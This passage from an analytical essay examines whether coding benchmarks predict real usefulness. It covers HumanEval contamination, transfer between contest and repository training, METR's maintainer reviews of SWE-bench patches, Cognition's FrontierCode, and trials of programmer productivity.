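Commercial models, and open models before instruction tuning, scored about the same on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, but many of the fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems. The larger DeepSeek-Instruct-33B trailed GPT-4-Turbo by only 4.3 points on the HumanEval tasks but by 16.2 on LiveCodeBench. One would expect this pattern if function scores rank models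 well until developers start training for them.

Fine-tuning still helped on the new problems. Three of the larger open models scored 7 to 10 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the models they were fine-tuned from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the training data for open models may be less varied than that for commercial ones, which would explain why the gains carried over less well. Their comparison doesn't measure how well gains carry over to work on whole classes or repositories, because contest problems are also self-contained.

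### Contamination of HumanEval and MBPP

Contamination can also raise a model's score on a benchmark, and there is little reason to expect such a gain to carry over to the other kind of task. HumanEval's hand-written tasks were new in 2021, but people have since copied them widely. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub projects and found every HumanEval task at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They cite earlier work that found 12.2% of HumanEval in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, two large collections of training data. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leakage detector flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test tasks.

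Reworded copies are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are examples that teach a model to solve a benchmark task even though the wording or code differs. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different code. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task. The standard filters they tried, combined, removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

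They then measured the effect by training Olmo 3 on copies of half of the MBPP tasks. Exact copies raised its score on those tasks by 17 points. Reworded copies raised its score by 7 points on the other half, which it had not trained on. Across the benchmarks in the study, such gains mostly did not extend to related tests (HumanEval, in the case of MBPP), so a gain like the second one does not necessarily mean that a model has become better at programming.

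Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere added evol-instruct, a dataset that developers use in practice, to the training of one of Cohere's models. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on LBPP, a set of 161 newly written problems, did not change. LBPP is harder, so a small improvement might not show up there. The researchers also found that many evol-instruct examples were equivalent to HumanEval tasks. They suggest that the tasks may have leaked into the dataset, or that there may be so few distinct short exercises that a large enough dataset covers most of them.

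WizardCoder's large lead over SantaCoder on HumanEval almost disappeared on ClassEval. Its developers used the evol-instruct method but found little similarity between their training examples and HumanEval. Matton and colleagues found near-copies in a larger dataset of about 110,000 examples, so the two findings may not conflict. Even so, their result makes near-copies a more plausible explanation for WizardCoder's HumanEval score than its developers' check suggests.

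Contamination seems to distort rankings of models from many developers much less. Across the 28 models that Matton and colleagues compared, the Spearman correlation between HumanEval and LBPP is 0.95. They stress that the order of models changes between the two benchmarks, and Mistral Large does fall from first on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP. Still, HumanEval could predict the ranking on unseen problems very well, even though a HumanEval gain from one particular dataset did not predict a gain on them.

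### From contest problems to repositories

A more direct test is to train a model on self-contained problems and see whether it gets better at fixing issues in repositories. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models at Nvidia by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. They trained on one kind of task at a time and tested the models after each stage. The contest stage used 9,800 problems and rewarded only code that passed every test. The repository stage rewarded bug fixes that resembled the human ones.

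The table shows, in percentage points, how much each stage changed the scores of two of the models. The figures for the first stage come from subtracting the later changes from the total gain.

| Training stage | 8B model, LiveCodeBench | 8B model, SWE-bench Verified | 14B model, LiveCodeBench | 14B model, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | +10.5 | +2.1 | +9.2 | +4.3 |
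| Following instructions | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Contest problems | +4.1 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Repository fixes | −0.4 | +5.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 |

Contest training raised LiveCodeBench scores but barely changed SWE-bench Verified scores. A third model, also with 8 billion parameters, gained 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified at this stage. Each SWE-bench score is an average of four runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.1, so all three SWE-bench changes could be due to chance.

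Contest training may also have produced small but real gains on SWE-bench Verified. The first stage, which trained the models to give answers that people prefer, raised scores on both LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, partly by making the models less long-winded. In that stage, the 8B model gained about 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified for every point it gained on LiveCodeBench. At the same rate, contest training would have added 0.8 points to its SWE-bench Verified score, and it added 1.0. The same calculation predicts a gain of 1.1 points for the 14B model, but its score fell by 0.1. The contest gains were too small for this experiment to show whether they carry over.

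The results are clearer in the opposite direction. The repository stage raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 3.5 to 5.6 points, but no model's LiveCodeBench score changed by more than 0.4. That agrees with the JetBrains results, although Wang and colleagues used different training methods. In their setup, a fixed procedure found the relevant files and the model then wrote the fix without working as an agent, so these results provide little evidence about learning to explore a project.

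### Gains that carry over between repository-level tasks

Training on larger tasks can produce broader gains than the JetBrains study found. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The model improved on all six benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, where agents work for hours on a complete system, it solved five of the 20 tasks, up from one, using a scaffold it had never trained with.

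The researchers compared the model's work before and after training and concluded that it had learned to finish tasks properly. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. HumanEval tasks have few requirements to forget, so single-function tests might not show this kind of improvement at all.

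Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. But other recent studies found similar results. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised scores by 7.7 points on new issues from projects used in training and by 7.8 points on projects left out of training. *CodeMidas* (2026) reports gains on five outside benchmarks, including a rise from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE.

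All three studies used reinforcement learning, whereas most of the JetBrains checkpoints had learned by imitating records of successful fixes, which may partly explain the different results. DeepSWE-preview, trained by reinforcement learning alone, was the only one of the seven checkpoints to improve on most of the other tests. But its gains there were small, and Wang and colleagues' repository training, also by reinforcement learning, did not improve performance on contest problems. The similarity between the training and test tasks probably matters more. The three studies report gains only on benchmarks that involve larger programming jobs or command-line work, as the training did, and Mehta and colleagues did not test their model on single functions.

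## Does passing the tests mean the work is usable?

HumanEval, SWE-bench and DeepSWE all score code by running tests on it. In most projects, people called maintainers decide which changes to merge, or add permanently. They may reject working code because it is hard to read, has no tests of its own or repeats something the project already does. If test scores are a poor guide to what maintainers accept, a function benchmark could predict SWE-bench scores perfectly and still be little help to a team that needs code it can use.

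### Working code that was not ready to merge

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a small study of this gap. Its 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, with 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. Human programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests those programmers had written.

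The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four added too few tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems, such as being hard to read. One also got the main job wrong in a way the tests didn't catch. The patches that failed the tests had the same kinds of quality problems at broadly similar rates, so passing the tests was only weak evidence that a patch was well made.

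One stdlib task asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji. The human version calls a function that counts the characters. The agent instead wrote a helper that finds every place where the text can be split, and worked out the count from that. Tests can't detect the difference, but maintainers have extra code to look after.

Four passing patches are too few to estimate how often such code is mergeable. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough, a sample of four would contain no good ones one time in 16. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers. A patch can also be useful before it is ready to merge. METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time needed to do the task from scratch.

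### Maintainers judge patches that passed SWE-bench

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The oldest model dated from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet than the one in the August study.

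The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this rate as the best anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks but wrote an acceptable patch for only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

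The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, and using the ends of that range instead would give a gap of 16 or 30 points. So the gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

Strict reviewing can't easily explain the whole gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores. Maintainers also rejected some patches for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, not just for style.

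Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found for many of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, but correcting for the error rate barely changed the results.

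### Whether the order of models survives

METR's data give some idea of whether models rank in the same order when maintainers, rather than tests, judge their work. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
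|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second to joint last. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, although its test results were almost the same as Claude Opus 4's.

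The time horizons are rough, though. Most SWE-bench tasks take people between a few minutes and an hour, so METR extrapolated some of these figures, and a difference between two and six minutes may mean little. Five models are also too few to show how often rankings change.

The evidence on improvement over time is even weaker. From older to newer models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR's results therefore show that test scores overstate how much of the work is acceptable, but they don't show that progress on the tests fails to carry over to acceptance.

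### Feedback and local standards

The comparison with people is uneven. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while the 47 human patches were the final versions that the projects had merged, and human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer asks for changes. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and that it isn't claiming the models can't write acceptable code. An agent that gets a patch accepted after one round of comments may be almost as useful as one that gets it right the first time, if the review doesn't take the maintainer long.

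Standards also differ between projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The two projects in the August study are also large and mature, with strict rules on documentation and testing. A small company writing a tool for its own staff may accept code that these projects would reject, so the test score would be a better estimate of how much of the code that company could use.

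### FrontierCode

Having people review every patch is slow, and different reviewers may reach different decisions. Cognition built FrontierCode to turn maintainers' judgement into criteria that a computer can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed what a good patch must do and marked some items as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the items it satisfies.

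Ordinary tests check some of the items. For other items, a program checks that the patch doesn't touch unrelated files, or that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as they should if they detect the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a long warning will go there. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting a patch, so the patch failed even though it behaved correctly.

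Cognition followed with FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, drawing tasks from 55% more projects and adding 43% more blockers. Some of the criteria concern thoroughness, so if a task describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. SWE-bench Verified also contains tests for unmentioned bugs, but OpenAI counted those as faults in the benchmark. The difference is whether a careful programmer could work out the extra requirement from the task and the code, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

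Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Anthropic's November 2026 launch comparison, at 49.1%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, though at a lower effort setting than Fable. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

Fable's score of 49.1% doesn't measure the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. Patches that fail a blocker score zero and the rest score at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of the patches must clear all the blockers, and the share is probably higher.

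The score also depends heavily on which tasks Cognition includes. On the original version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50. None of these figures estimates how often the model's everyday work is mergeable, because the tasks are not a random sample of that work.

FrontierCode can show whether models rank differently when quality counts toward the score. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists seven models' scores on FrontierCode 1.1 and on benchmarks scored only by running tests. The table gives the scores for three of the benchmarks, in percent.

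| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 74.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 | 55.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 27.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0 | 67.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5 | 72.7 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 21.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 7.6 |

The Spearman rank correlation between model scores on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4 is 0.82. Between FrontierCode and DeepSWE it is 0.54, mostly because Fable 5.1 is second on one and sixth on the other. Excluding Fable raises the correlation to 0.83. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of FrontierCode, the correlation was 0.66 for six models. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models, but they suggest that grading for quality changes the ranking no more than choosing new tasks does. Test scores may therefore be a reasonable guide to which model writes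 more mergeable code, even if they overstate how much of it is mergeable.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the coding agent Devin and makes the SWE-2 model. SWE-2 did badly on FrontierCode 2.0, so the company doesn't seem to have designed the new version to favour its own model. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also stops outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models ran in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the ranking partly reflects the scaffolds.

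### Whether programmers work faster

Whether AI saves programmers time is a separate question from whether its patches pass tests or would be accepted by a maintainer. METR measured the time directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected to be faster. The result surprised many researchers because agents at the time could already resolve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

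METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated the benefit. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

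Neither trial compared models with different benchmark scores, so they can't show whether a better score means more help. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison. In the study, 243 people, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many small coding tasks as they could. Some tasks came from HumanEval, and others involved rearranging data or editing existing code. One group had no AI. The others had either autocomplete suggestions or a chat window, powered by one of seven models ranging from the small CodeLlama-7b to GPT-4o. As in real work, the models couldn't see a task unless the participant described it.

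People were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, mainly because they finished tasks sooner. This held for both autocomplete and chat, and it is some of the best evidence that function scores reflect real usefulness. But the gains were not proportional to the gaps in benchmark scores, and each group had only about 30 people, which makes the size of the gains hard to measure. The tasks also fitted in a single file, and an experienced programmer could finish each in under 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether function scores predict how much a model helps with a large project.

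Mozannar and colleagues also recorded how often people accepted the models' suggestions or copied code from the chat. These rates tended to rise with how helpful people thought the model was, but not necessarily with how well they did when using it.

That finding matters for *Copilot Arena*, which ranks models by having programmers choose between two models' suggestions while working in their own code editor. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected over 11,604 votes on ten models, and its ranking differed from those of fixed benchmarks. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair of models received about 258, enough to detect a clear preference but not a slight one. The researchers suggest the rankings differ because everyday coding is unlike benchmark tasks. They may also differ because programmers prefer suggestions that look good over ones that save them time. A benchmark that disagrees with the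 votes is therefore not necessarily a worse guide to which model helps programmers more.
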